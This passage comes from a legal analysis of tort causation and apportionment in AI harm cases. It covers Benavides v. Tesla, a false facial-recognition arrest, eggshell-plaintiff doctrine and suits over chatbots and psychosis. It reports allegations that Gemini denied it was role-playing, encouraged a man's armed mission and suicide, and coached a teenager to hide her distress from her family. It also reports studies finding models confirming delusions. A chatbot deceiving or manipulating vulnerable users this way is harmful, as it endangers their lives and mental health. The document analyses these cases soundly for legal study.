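These were small experiments without real patients. Doctors might be more careful when someone's health depends on the answer, or less careful at the end of a long shift. But the results make it hard to argue that a doctor accepting a wrong answer is unforeseeable. If a system is wrong about 200 of every 10,000 patients and reviewers correct 80% of its errors, 40 patients are left with a wrong diagnosis. The developer can predict roughly how many errors doctors will miss, even though it cannot know which doctors will miss which errors.

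Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, puts such cases in a category where the AI decides what to do, and the human decides whether and how to carry it out. He compares them with professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation, and would use the interaction log to find where things went wrong. The log could show what the system told the doctor and how confidently, but it usually can't show whether the doctor thought about the answer or just clicked "accept".

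### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The leading American verdict on a careless operator arose from a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the night of April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to pick it up.

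The road ended at a T-junction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither warned McGee nor braked. It hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

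McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds' travel at his speed. He also accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, even with Autopilot on.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, claiming that its design and marketing had encouraged this kind of inattention. Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but it let them switch the feature on elsewhere, including on Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs also argued that the car did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and that it should have warned McGee or braked.

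The evidence about monitoring was particularly damaging. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving. He had often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the final drive, he had already been locked out once and was one warning chime away from another lockout.

Tesla had aired a commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there was no evidence that McGee saw it, and he didn't think Elon Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. But he had probably watched online videos about its features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes.

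Judge Beth Bloom sent the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to trial, and the jury reached its verdict on August 1, 2025. It found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that the jury accepted the arguments about where drivers could use Autopilot and how the car monitored them.

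The award totaled $329 million, with $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation, which Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Adding the punitive damages brings Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

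### Why the driver's fault did not relieve Tesla

Tesla's main argument before trial was that McGee was the sole proximate cause of the crash. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several proximate causes, and none of them has to be the "exclusive or even the primary cause". The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design led drivers, and McGee in particular, to become complacent and rely on it too much. If a jury believed that, his inattention resulted partly from the defect and could not be an independent event that relieved Tesla of liability.

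Tesla also had reason to foresee such inattention. After an earlier fatal crash, federal accident investigators recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict these systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Carmakers monitor drivers because some of them will stop watching the road, so a carmaker would struggle to argue that a driver's inattention was extraordinary.

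After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked for judgment in its favour or a new trial. It cited *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* (1980), in which a federal appeals court applying Florida law held that a pilot's careless pre-flight check, not the aircraft's design, had caused a crash. *Kroon* would be a closer match if there had been evidence that the aircraft's design encouraged pilots to skip the check. Tesla also argued that its 33% share of the fault was far too high, given how recklessly McGee had driven.

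Tesla's arguments on factual cause are stronger. McGee knew the road and had stopped at that sign dozens of times. His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped by itself in those conditions. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers ran the same stop sign without it.

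But the plaintiffs did not have to exclude that possibility. They had to show that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road or had suspended him after repeated lockouts. The 23 lockouts support that claim, although they are also consistent with a driver who would have been careless in any car. I think a reasonable jury could have decided this either way.

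The judge refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the results of McGee's "extraordinary recklessness" and that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. The word "extraordinary" would matter to a superseding-cause defence, but it fits poorly here because the car had already locked McGee out 23 times. The appeal was still pending in August,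 according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), so the verdict could still be overturned.

Other juries and courts have been less willing to hold anyone but the driver responsible. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The plaintiffs in that trial sued on behalf of the driver over his own crash, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong.

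Texas courts may also be more receptive to Tesla's argument. In *Werner Enterprises v. Blake* (2025), a pickup lost control on an icy highway and crossed into the path of an 18-wheeler that was going too fast for the conditions. The plaintiffs proved that a safer speed would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The Supreme Court of Texas still held that the truck's speed had only "furnished the condition" for the injuries, and that the pickup's loss of control was their sole proximate cause. But the truck driver had done nothing to make the pickup lose control, whereas the plaintiffs in *Benavides* said that Autopilot had made McGee careless.

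### A false facial-recognition match

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit is a better example for a company that wants to blame the operator. In 2018 a thief took watches from a shop, and police later ran a blurry image from the security video through facial-recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photo. The report on the match carried a prominent notice that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and that officers needed more evidence before making an arrest.

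The detective did not establish where Williams had been at the time of the theft. Instead, the police put his photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video, and she picked him out. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

Williams sued the city and its police, not the software company, and his main claims were about civil rights rather than negligence. Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone. So no court decided whether the officers' conduct would have relieved the company of liability.

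If he had sued the company, it would have had a better superseding-cause argument than Tesla had. The notice on the match itself ruled out what the police went on to do. The police also had months to check the match, whereas McGee had seconds to look up. Tesla also knew from the 23 lockouts that this particular driver was misusing its system, and the company had no equivalent warning about the police.

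That argument has since weakened. In January 2025, a *Washington Post* investigation found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a facial-recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, often against the departments' own policies. A company that knows this can foresee that some officers will ignore the notice. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the company should have done more than print a notice, for example by showing several candidate faces instead of one.

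### The telephone nurse

The nurse's mistake is not a superseding cause even if, as the clinic chain will point out, she was a trained professional, did not work for the chain, and was the last person who could have sent Ana to hospital. Switching off the alert was careless because, without it, people might not notice an emergency in time, and the nurse did not notice this one in time.

In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (Court of Appeal, 2011), an English case with similar facts, a family doctor negligently delayed sending a baby with an infection to hospital. The hospital then treated her negligently too, and she suffered permanent hip damage. The doctor argued that an earlier referral would have made no difference, because the hospital would have been just as careless. By a majority, the court held the doctor liable.

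The chain remains liable whether or not Ana told the nurse that her clinic's chatbot had advised rest. If she did, the nurse may have trusted that advice, as many of the doctors did in the trials, and the chain would then have helped to cause the mistake it wants to blame for the injury. If she did not, the nurse's mistake was independent of the chatbot, but it was still an ordinary failure to recognise an emergency. The nurse's carelessness affects how the defendants share the loss.

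The result might be different if the nurse had read the chatbot conversation, realised that Ana probably had a brain bleed, and told her to stay at home anyway because the local hospital was busy.

### When an operator's lapse is superseding

That version of the facts resembles *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances* (New York, 1962). Firefighters were trying to revive a girl who had nearly drowned. One of them gave a nurse chemical heating blocks, which she put directly against the girl's skin, causing severe burns. The blocks needed to be wrapped first, but they carried no warning. There was evidence that the firefighter had been taught to wrap them and didn't tell the nurse. New York's highest court ordered a new trial because the jury should have been told that his silence could relieve the company that sold the blocks of liability if he actually knew of the danger.

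Nearly every operator knows, as McGee did, that AI systems make mistakes, but they can still be misled by a particular answer. An operator who knows that the answer is wrong is no longer being misled by the system, and what they do next is much more clearly their own decision.

The operator also needs enough time, information and authority to put things right. Under section 452 of the Restatement (Second), responsibility for preventing the harm can sometimes shift entirely from the original wrongdoer to someone else. Yao discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, then kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. If their client had sued OpenAI over the damage to his case, the lawyers' decision to keep defending the citations would have been a much better candidate for a superseding cause than their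 initial failure to check them, which would have been a foreseeable lapse.

| Fact about the operator | Does it make the lapse superseding? |
|---|---|
| Knew that this output was wrong and acted on it anyway | Often |
| Received a specific warning of the error, with the time and authority to correct it | Sometimes, especially if responsibility had clearly passed to the operator |
| Behaved in an extraordinary way that the safeguards were never meant to address | Usually |
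| Trusted a plausible answer without checking it | Rarely, because this is a foreseeable mistake |
| Had a professional or legal duty to check | Not by itself; McGee had a duty to watch the road |
| Was the last person who could have prevented the injury | Not by itself |
| Was more to blame than the company | No, but it reduces the company's share of fault |
| Worked under terms that required human review | Not by itself, particularly if the company knew that reviewers often skipped it |

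## The unusually vulnerable victim

Ana's blood thinner made her brain bleed more dangerous than it would have been for most people. Under the eggshell-plaintiff rule, the clinic chain still cannot limit its payment to the injury an ordinary patient would have suffered.

Under Section 31 of the Restatement (Third), a defendant is liable for all of the harm even if the plaintiff's existing physical or mental condition makes it "of a greater magnitude or different type than might reasonably be expected". The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the claim, including a breach or a defect and some harm of a foreseeable kind, but need not prove that anyone could have foreseen how bad the injury would be.

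In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), an English galvanising worker had too little protection from a tank of molten metal, and a splash burned his lip. The burn set off a cancer in tissue that was already premalignant, and he died three years later. Lord Parker held the employer liable for the death because a burn was foreseeable, even though nobody could have foreseen the cancer.

American courts have applied the rule to mental illness set off by minor accidents. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (Second Circuit, 1970), a 14-year-old girl was in a car crash that left her with no bodily injury. She began behaving strangely within minutes, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. The jury found for the defendants, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because jurors should have been allowed to consider whether the crash had set off an illness to which she was already prone. In *Bartolone v. Jeckovich*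 (New York, 1984), a 48-year-old carpenter and keen bodybuilder only strained his neck and back in a four-car collision, but then had a psychotic breakdown from which he never recovered. The trial judge set aside the jury's $500,000 verdict, but an appeals court restored it.

### Two limits on the rule

Courts are stricter about claims for purely emotional harm, where nothing has injured or endangered the plaintiff's body. They often ask first how a person of ordinary sensitivity would have reacted. In *Mustapha v. Culligan* (2008), a man saw dead flies in an unopened bottle of drinking water and developed a major depressive disorder. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the supplier had been careless and caused his illness, but he lost because he had not shown that a person of ordinary fortitude would have suffered serious injury. If he had shown that, he could have recovered damages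 for his full illness under the eggshell rule.

*Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980) set a similar threshold in California for serious emotional distress. A death or a physical injury from self-harm is not purely emotional harm, so families suing over a suicide are more likely to avoid this limit than a user who became depressed or delusional but was never physically hurt. The company may still argue that the chatbot's only direct effect was emotional.

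The second limit is that the defendant does not pay for what the earlier condition would have caused anyway. Lord Parker substantially reduced the award to Smith's widow because her husband might have developed cancer without the burn. The *Steinhauser* court likewise said that the defendants could seek a discount if they showed that the girl's condition was bound to get worse. The effect depends on what the condition was doing before the defendant's wrong:

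| Earlier condition | Effect of the wrong | What the defendant pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant, and might never have caused trouble | Sets it off | The whole illness, perhaps with a discount for the risk that it would have appeared anyway |
| Already causing symptoms | Makes them worse | The worsening |
| Bound to cause the same illness later | Brings it forward | The extra years of illness |

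Psychiatrists can rarely say what percentage of an illness each cause produced. In *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963), Colorado's highest court held that if the jury cannot separate the harm the defendant caused from the plaintiff's earlier condition, the defendant pays for the entire harm. Other courts require the plaintiff to prove how much of the harm the defendant caused. Which rule a court follows could decide many chatbot cases.

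### Vulnerable users as part of the audience

A careless driver endangers everyone on the road, so the courts in *Steinhauser* and *Bartolone* could consider whether the driving was careless without looking at the victim's mental health. A chatbot that plays along with a user's fantasy may be harmless for nearly everyone but dangerous for a few. The company can then argue that it wasn't careless, and the eggshell rule doesn't rebut that argument. The plaintiff has to show that reasonable care includes protecting those few users.

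The best precedent on unusually vulnerable victims is *Haley v London Electricity Board* (House of Lords, 1965). Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the approach as a barrier. The hammer was enough to protect people who could see, but a blind man walking carefully with a stick missed it, fell and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because blind people, who made up about one in 500 Londoners, often walked alone in the city, and a suitable barrier would have been easy to provide.

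OpenAI published comparable figures in October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users. It estimated how many of them showed signs of a mental health emergency in their ChatGPT conversations in a given week.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number among 800 million | Number among 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (1 in 667) | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 |
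| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% (about 1 in 1,430) | 560,000 | 700,000 |

The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people twice. The figures are also based on what people typed rather than on medical diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. A later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), used a different measure and found signs of severe user vulnerability in roughly one in 300 of the about 1.5 million Claude conversations it examined.

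These shares are close to the one in *Haley*, and they represent far more people. A company that has counted such users will find it hard to claim it had only ordinary users in mind. A user's fragility is therefore relevant to whether the company was careless and whether the design was defective, as well as to damages.

It does not follow that the company was careless. A trench needs only a better barrier, whereas a chatbot that treats every dark message as an emergency will frustrate novelists, nurses and people who just want to talk about a bad week. The jury has to weigh those costs too. On this point OpenAI's announcement helps plaintiffs, because it also reported that an update had raised the share of satisfactory replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems from 27% to 92%. OpenAI did its own grading, and a better reply doesn't prove a healthier user.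 Still, such a large gain from one update suggests that a safer design was feasible. (Evidence rules often stop plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier negligence, though California allows it in strict liability cases.)

The argument is stronger when the company knows about the individual's vulnerability. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), a chip of metal blinded a garage worker in his only good eye. The House of Lords held that his employer, who knew about his sight, might have to provide him with goggles even if it did not have to provide them to his colleagues. A user who tells a chatbot about a psychiatric diagnosis, or whose messages repeatedly trigger a safety system, could make a similar argument. The company would reply that a line in a chat log does not give it the kind of knowledge an employer has of a worker.

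### Do chatbots start delusions or worsen existing ones?

A company may owe damages for the whole illness if its chatbot started a person's psychosis, but it owes only for the worsening if the psychosis already existed and the chatbot made it worse. The research so far provides much stronger evidence that chatbots worsen existing psychosis than that they start it.

*Delusions by Design?* (Morrin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published accounts of people who became delusional while using chatbots. It concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusions, particularly in people already prone to psychosis. It could not establish whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people without that vulnerability.

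*"You're Not Crazy"*, a case report by Pierre and colleagues (2025), describes the closest thing to a new illness. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. But she had a history of depression, was taking prescription stimulants and had gone without sleep, any of which could have contributed. A defence expert would emphasise the stimulants.

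Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, in several cases by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could find only what clinicians had written down. But everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, so the study cannot show how chatbots affect healthy people.

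Other researchers have examined what the chatbots say. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which the user grows steadily more delusional. The models often confirmed the delusions and offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. This is useful evidence of a design problem in the models of 2025, but the study involved no real users. Moore and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers noted that such messages might keep people talking, or might simply appear after people have talked for a long time.

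OpenAI's figure of 560,000 users does not settle the question either. Roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a company with 800 million users should expect more than two million of them to have it, whatever its product does. To show that chatbots increase that number, researchers would need to follow similar groups of users and non-users over time and compare them.

A plaintiff with a predisposition to psychosis doesn't need to prove that chatbots can make a perfectly healthy person psychotic, because the eggshell rule protects people who were already vulnerable. The argument that only vulnerable people are affected is therefore weak on damages, but it is stronger where liability first depends on how a person of ordinary fortitude would have been affected.

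### *Gavalas v. Google*

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). His family says the chatbot's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, the voice version. He came to believe that Gemini was conscious and was his wife. In late September he went armed to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a robot, but no truck came. He died by suicide on October 2. His father, Joel, sued in federal court in California in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had encouraged both the mission and the suicide.

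The lawsuit calls Jonathan a "vulnerable user", though he had no documented history of mental health problems (Jargon, 2026, *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*) and ran the daily operations of his father's company until late September. A person without a mental illness can still be vulnerable when under strain. The family's lawyer told O'Brien (2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*) that Jonathan was going through a divorce and had turned to Gemini partly for comfort. *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) reports that police had charged him in January 2025 with domestic violence against his wife, to which he pleaded not guilty, and that a September agreement with prosecutors barred him from contacting her.

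Google could use these troubles in two ways. If it argues only that they made him easier to harm, the eggshell rule defeats that argument, and the award stays the same. If it argues that they would have led to a breakdown or a suicide without Gemini, it is disputing factual cause, and the rule doesn't help his father. The father's lawyers will point out that many people go through a divorce and very few come to believe that they are married to a chatbot. That is persuasive, but less so than it sounds, because people with psychosis have long built delusions out of whatever technology was around them, including radio and television. A delusion about Gemini shows where its content came from, but not whether he would otherwise have become delusional about something else.

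The timing may be better evidence, since he had no known earlier episode and deteriorated within about two months of starting to use Gemini. The voice feature could matter too. Jargon mentions a paper by German and Danish researchers who suspect that voice chatbots blur the line between human and machine more than text chatbots do, but they have not yet tested this.

On breach, the family's best argument is that his condition became visible. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that the family faults Google for not building in alerts to identify psychosis and suicidal thoughts. The family also alleges that his messages triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags inside Google, according to Chow, and that Google never restricted his account. If that is right, *Paris* becomes relevant, because Google's systems had picked out this particular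 user. The dates of the flags will matter, because Google would have had weeks to act if all 38 came in August but only hours if they clustered on the last day.

Google replies, in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". Jargon's account of the transcripts partly supports this. Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed. Beck reports, from Google's court filing, that when Gemini once tried to stop out of concern for his safety, he said it had misinterpreted him.

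A reminder might be enough care for an ordinary user. It is a weak safeguard for someone who is delusional, because delusions persist despite contrary evidence, and the chatbot undoes any good the reminder did if it goes back to playing his wife a few messages later. The complaint also alleges that when he asked in August whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". If the logs confirm this, the chatbot talked him out of a doubt that might have protected him.

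Google asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026, on grounds that had little to do with his vulnerability. It argued that the claims concern the chatbot's output, not its design, and raise difficult free-speech questions, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). It also argued that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December.

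### A user who was already ill, and one who was not

A California man with bipolar disorder says in a suit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He survived the attempt. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reports the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged manic thinking and behaviour.

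His diagnosis does not bar the claim, but by his own account the delusions came first. OpenAI will argue that the episode was already under way and that bipolar episodes recur regardless of what people read. He can therefore expect to recover only for the worsening, which might include the suicide attempt and its consequences.

He has an advantage over the Gavalas family, because a long illness usually leaves records. Suppose they show one hospital admission every four years, and then three in the year after these conversations. An expert could treat the earlier rate as what his illness would have caused anyway and attribute most of the extra admissions to the chatbot, provided nothing else had changed, such as his medication. Jonathan Gavalas has no such baseline. Like the estates in the Soelberg killings and Adam Raine's parents, the man must also answer the argument that the illness alone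 explains what happened. Unlike them, he can testify about what he believed before and after each conversation.

The plaintiffs in *Emma v. Google*, filed on November 4, 2026, describe a victim who was not unusually vulnerable beforehand. *Emma v. Google* (EdTech Law Center, 2026), a page by the family's lawyers, calls Emma a "previously active, well-adjusted" 13-year-old. The plaintiffs allege that Gemini, which appeared in Google Search on her school laptop, told her she had several severe psychological disorders and coached her to hide her distress from her family. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that she had been writing to Gemini about suicidal thoughts for months before the school told her parents.

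If Emma was healthy, there is little reason to reduce her damages for an earlier condition. Her lawyers also don't need statistics like OpenAI's to show that vulnerable users were foreseeable, because a company that supplies laptops to schools knows that children will use them. Her suit includes a claim for infliction of emotional distress, which may depend on how a person of ordinary sensitivity would react. The fair comparison would be with an ordinary 13-year-old, and Google would have trouble arguing that an ordinary 13-year-old would not be distressed by a diagnosis of severe mental illness.

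### Ana's award

Ana's use of a blood thinner does not reduce her $2,000,000 in damages. Late treatment of an urgent condition was the foreseeable kind of harm, so the clinic chain pays for her full disability even if most patients would have had only a headache. Because many clinic patients take blood thinners, switching the alert off is also harder to defend.

The medicine could still weaken her case on factual cause. If 60% of patients on blood thinners end up disabled after prompt treatment and 85% after late treatment, the chance that the delay made the difference is (85 − 60)/85, or about 29%, and she would lose. The eggshell rule would not help her prove causation, because it only increases what a defendant pays for an injury it caused.

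An unrelated illness can reduce the award. Ana's economic losses include $600,000 in earnings, spread evenly over the ten years she had expected to work. If the chain shows that another illness would have ended her work after five years anyway, her award falls by $300,000, to $1,700,000. The House of Lords made the same kind of deduction in *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), where a spinal disease disabled a butcher three years after he injured his back at work, and his employer owed him lost earnings only up to that point. The rest of Ana's award stays the same unless the other illness would have required some of the same care.

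If the illness was only a possibility, the deduction depends on the court. An English judge would normally reduce the damages in proportion to the chance, so a 40% risk of losing those five years would take $120,000 off the $300,000. Many American courts would instead ask whether the illness was reasonably probable, and at 40% might deduct nothing.

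## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and others

If a court can use the evidence to separate the injury into parts with different causes, a wrongdoer pays only for the parts it helped to cause. Fault percentages matter when several people caused the same part.

### Injuries that come in parts

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane. A driverless taxi from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, then hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi immediately tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*). She survived with severe injuries. The police cited both the pedestrian and the Nissan's driver, who had fled,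 and thought the driver "most at fault", according to an investigation by Cruise's lawyers that the company filed with state regulators (Cruise, 2024).

The crashworthiness rule deals with a similar problem. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (Eighth Circuit, 1968), a head-on collision drove a car's steering column into the driver's head. The court held that a carmaker whose design makes a crash more harmful is liable for the added injury, even if the design did not cause the crash.

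Suppose, using invented figures, that the pedestrian's losses came to $5 million and that the Nissan alone would have caused $1 million of them. On the same reasoning, Cruise could owe at most the other $4 million. The Nissan's driver could still be liable for all $5 million, because he put her in the taxi's path, where a second collision was an obvious danger. Separating the injury therefore mainly helps defendants who come later in the chain of causation.

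Cruise might argue for an even smaller share, because it says its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian, which would leave the company responsible only for the dragging. Koopman disagrees in part. The car had sped up while she was crossing in front of it, and it took about half a second to brake hard after she landed in its lane. Instant braking would have narrowly avoided hitting her, although he accepts that it may be unrealistic to eliminate all delay. The dragging is much harder to defend, since the investigators thought a human driver would not have made that mistake.

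If doctors cannot tell which impact caused which injury, a manufacturer whose defective product increased the harm is liable for all of it under the Restatement (Third) on products liability. *Huddell v. Levin* (Third Circuit, 1976) instead required the plaintiff to prove how much harm the defect had added. No court had to choose between these rules in the Cruise case, because the pedestrian reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million.

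Ana's disability cannot be divided in this way. The nurse service could argue that it caused only part of the disability, because the nurse spoke to her only in the evening, after hours of delay. But if going to hospital that evening would probably still have prevented the disability, the nurse's mistake was a cause of all of it, and if it was already too late, the service owes nothing.

### Reducing the award for the victim's own fault

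Suppose a jury finds that everyone in Ana's case was careless. It assigns 45% of the fault to the clinics for switching off the alert, 20% to the developer for releasing a model that often missed head injuries, 20% to the nurse service for its nurse's advice, and 15% to Ana for waiting as her headache got worse.

A court first accounts for the injured person's own share of the fault. Under pure comparative fault, it reduces her damages by that percentage. Modified comparative fault works the same way until her share reaches a cut-off, after which she recovers nothing. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault on her part generally bars her claim.

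| Rule | Ana 15% at fault | Ana 50% at fault | Ana 51% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $1,700,000 | $1,000,000 | $980,000 |
| Modified, no recovery above 50% | $1,700,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Modified, no recovery at 50% or above | $1,700,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

California has used pure comparative negligence since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). Florida did too until 2023, when the legislature barred most negligence plaintiffs who are more than 50% at fault from recovering damages, though not those suing for medical malpractice. If a jury in a chatbot case put 60% of the fault for a death on the user, the family would recover 40% of its losses in California and nothing in Florida.

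### How much one defendant can have to pay

That leaves $1,700,000 for the three defendants. Under several-only liability, each owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, Ana can collect the full amount from any one of them. Under a compromise California voters adopted in 1986, defendants in negligence cases are jointly and severally liable for economic losses but only severally liable for non-economic ones.

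| Rule | Calculation | Most the clinics can have to pay Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Several-only | 45% of $2,000,000 | $900,000 |
| California's split | 85% of $1,200,000 ($1,020,000) plus 45% of $800,000 ($360,000) | $1,380,000 |
| Joint and several | 85% of $2,000,000 | $1,700,000 |

(The California figure ignores the state's cap on non-economic damages in medical malpractice, which the clinics would probably try to use.)

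Other states impose joint and several liability only on defendants above a threshold, often 50% or 51% of the fault. At 45%, the clinics would be just below the threshold and owe $900,000. If the jury moved six percentage points of fault from the developer to the clinics, the clinics could owe $1,700,000.

*Walt Disney World v. Wood* (Florida, 1987) is the standard example critics use against joint and several liability. A woman's fiancé rammed her car on a Disney ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and Disney had to pay 86% of the damages. Florida has since abolished the rule in most negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages in *Benavides*.

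The best argument for the rule is that each defendant's carelessness was a cause of the whole injury. If one of them can't pay, somebody has to bear the shortfall, and a careless company has a weaker claim to be spared than the person it hurt. That is a good reason to make the clinics cover the developer's share, but it is less convincing for a defendant with 1% of the fault. A threshold deals with that case, although a difference of a few percentage points in fault can then greatly change how much a defendant owes.

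English law and most Canadian provinces keep joint and several liability, although British Columbia drops it when the victim is partly at fault. The EU's new product liability directive also makes companies jointly liable when several are responsible for the same damage. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

### Contribution, and a developer that cannot pay

If the clinics pay Ana the full $1,700,000, they can seek repayment of the amount beyond their own share from the other wrongdoers, which is called contribution. They can claim $400,000 each from the developer and the nurse service. Ana gets her money first, and the clinics take on the work and risk of recovering those shares.

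A settlement can change how much the other defendants owe. Suppose the nurse service settles with Ana for $150,000 before trial. Some states subtract that amount, leaving the clinics liable for up to $1,550,000. Others subtract the service's 20% share, leaving $1,300,000, so Ana bears the loss if she settles for less than that share. In California, a settlement that the judge finds to be in good faith also protects the nurse service from contribution claims.

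If the developer is insolvent and nobody has settled, the developer's unpaid share of the damages may be reallocated to the other parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that American courts and statutes that reallocate such a share usually divide it in proportion to fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, for example, two solvent defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up bearing 20% and 80% of the damages. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law, the victim also bears part of the unpaid share, in proportion to the victim's own fault.

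| Rule | Ana collects | Clinics pay in the end | Nurse service pays in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $1,300,000 | $900,000 | $400,000 |
| California's split | $1,540,000 | $1,066,000 | $474,000 |
| Shortfall shared by everyone at fault, including Ana | $1,625,000 | $1,125,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several | $1,700,000 | $1,177,000 | $523,000 |

Ana might recover slightly less than this in California. In *Ambriz v. Kress*, an appeal court there approved a division that made a partly careless plaintiff bear part of an insolvent defendant's share. If a court divided the developer's $240,000 share of the economic loss the same way, she would lose another $45,000.

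### Indemnity clauses

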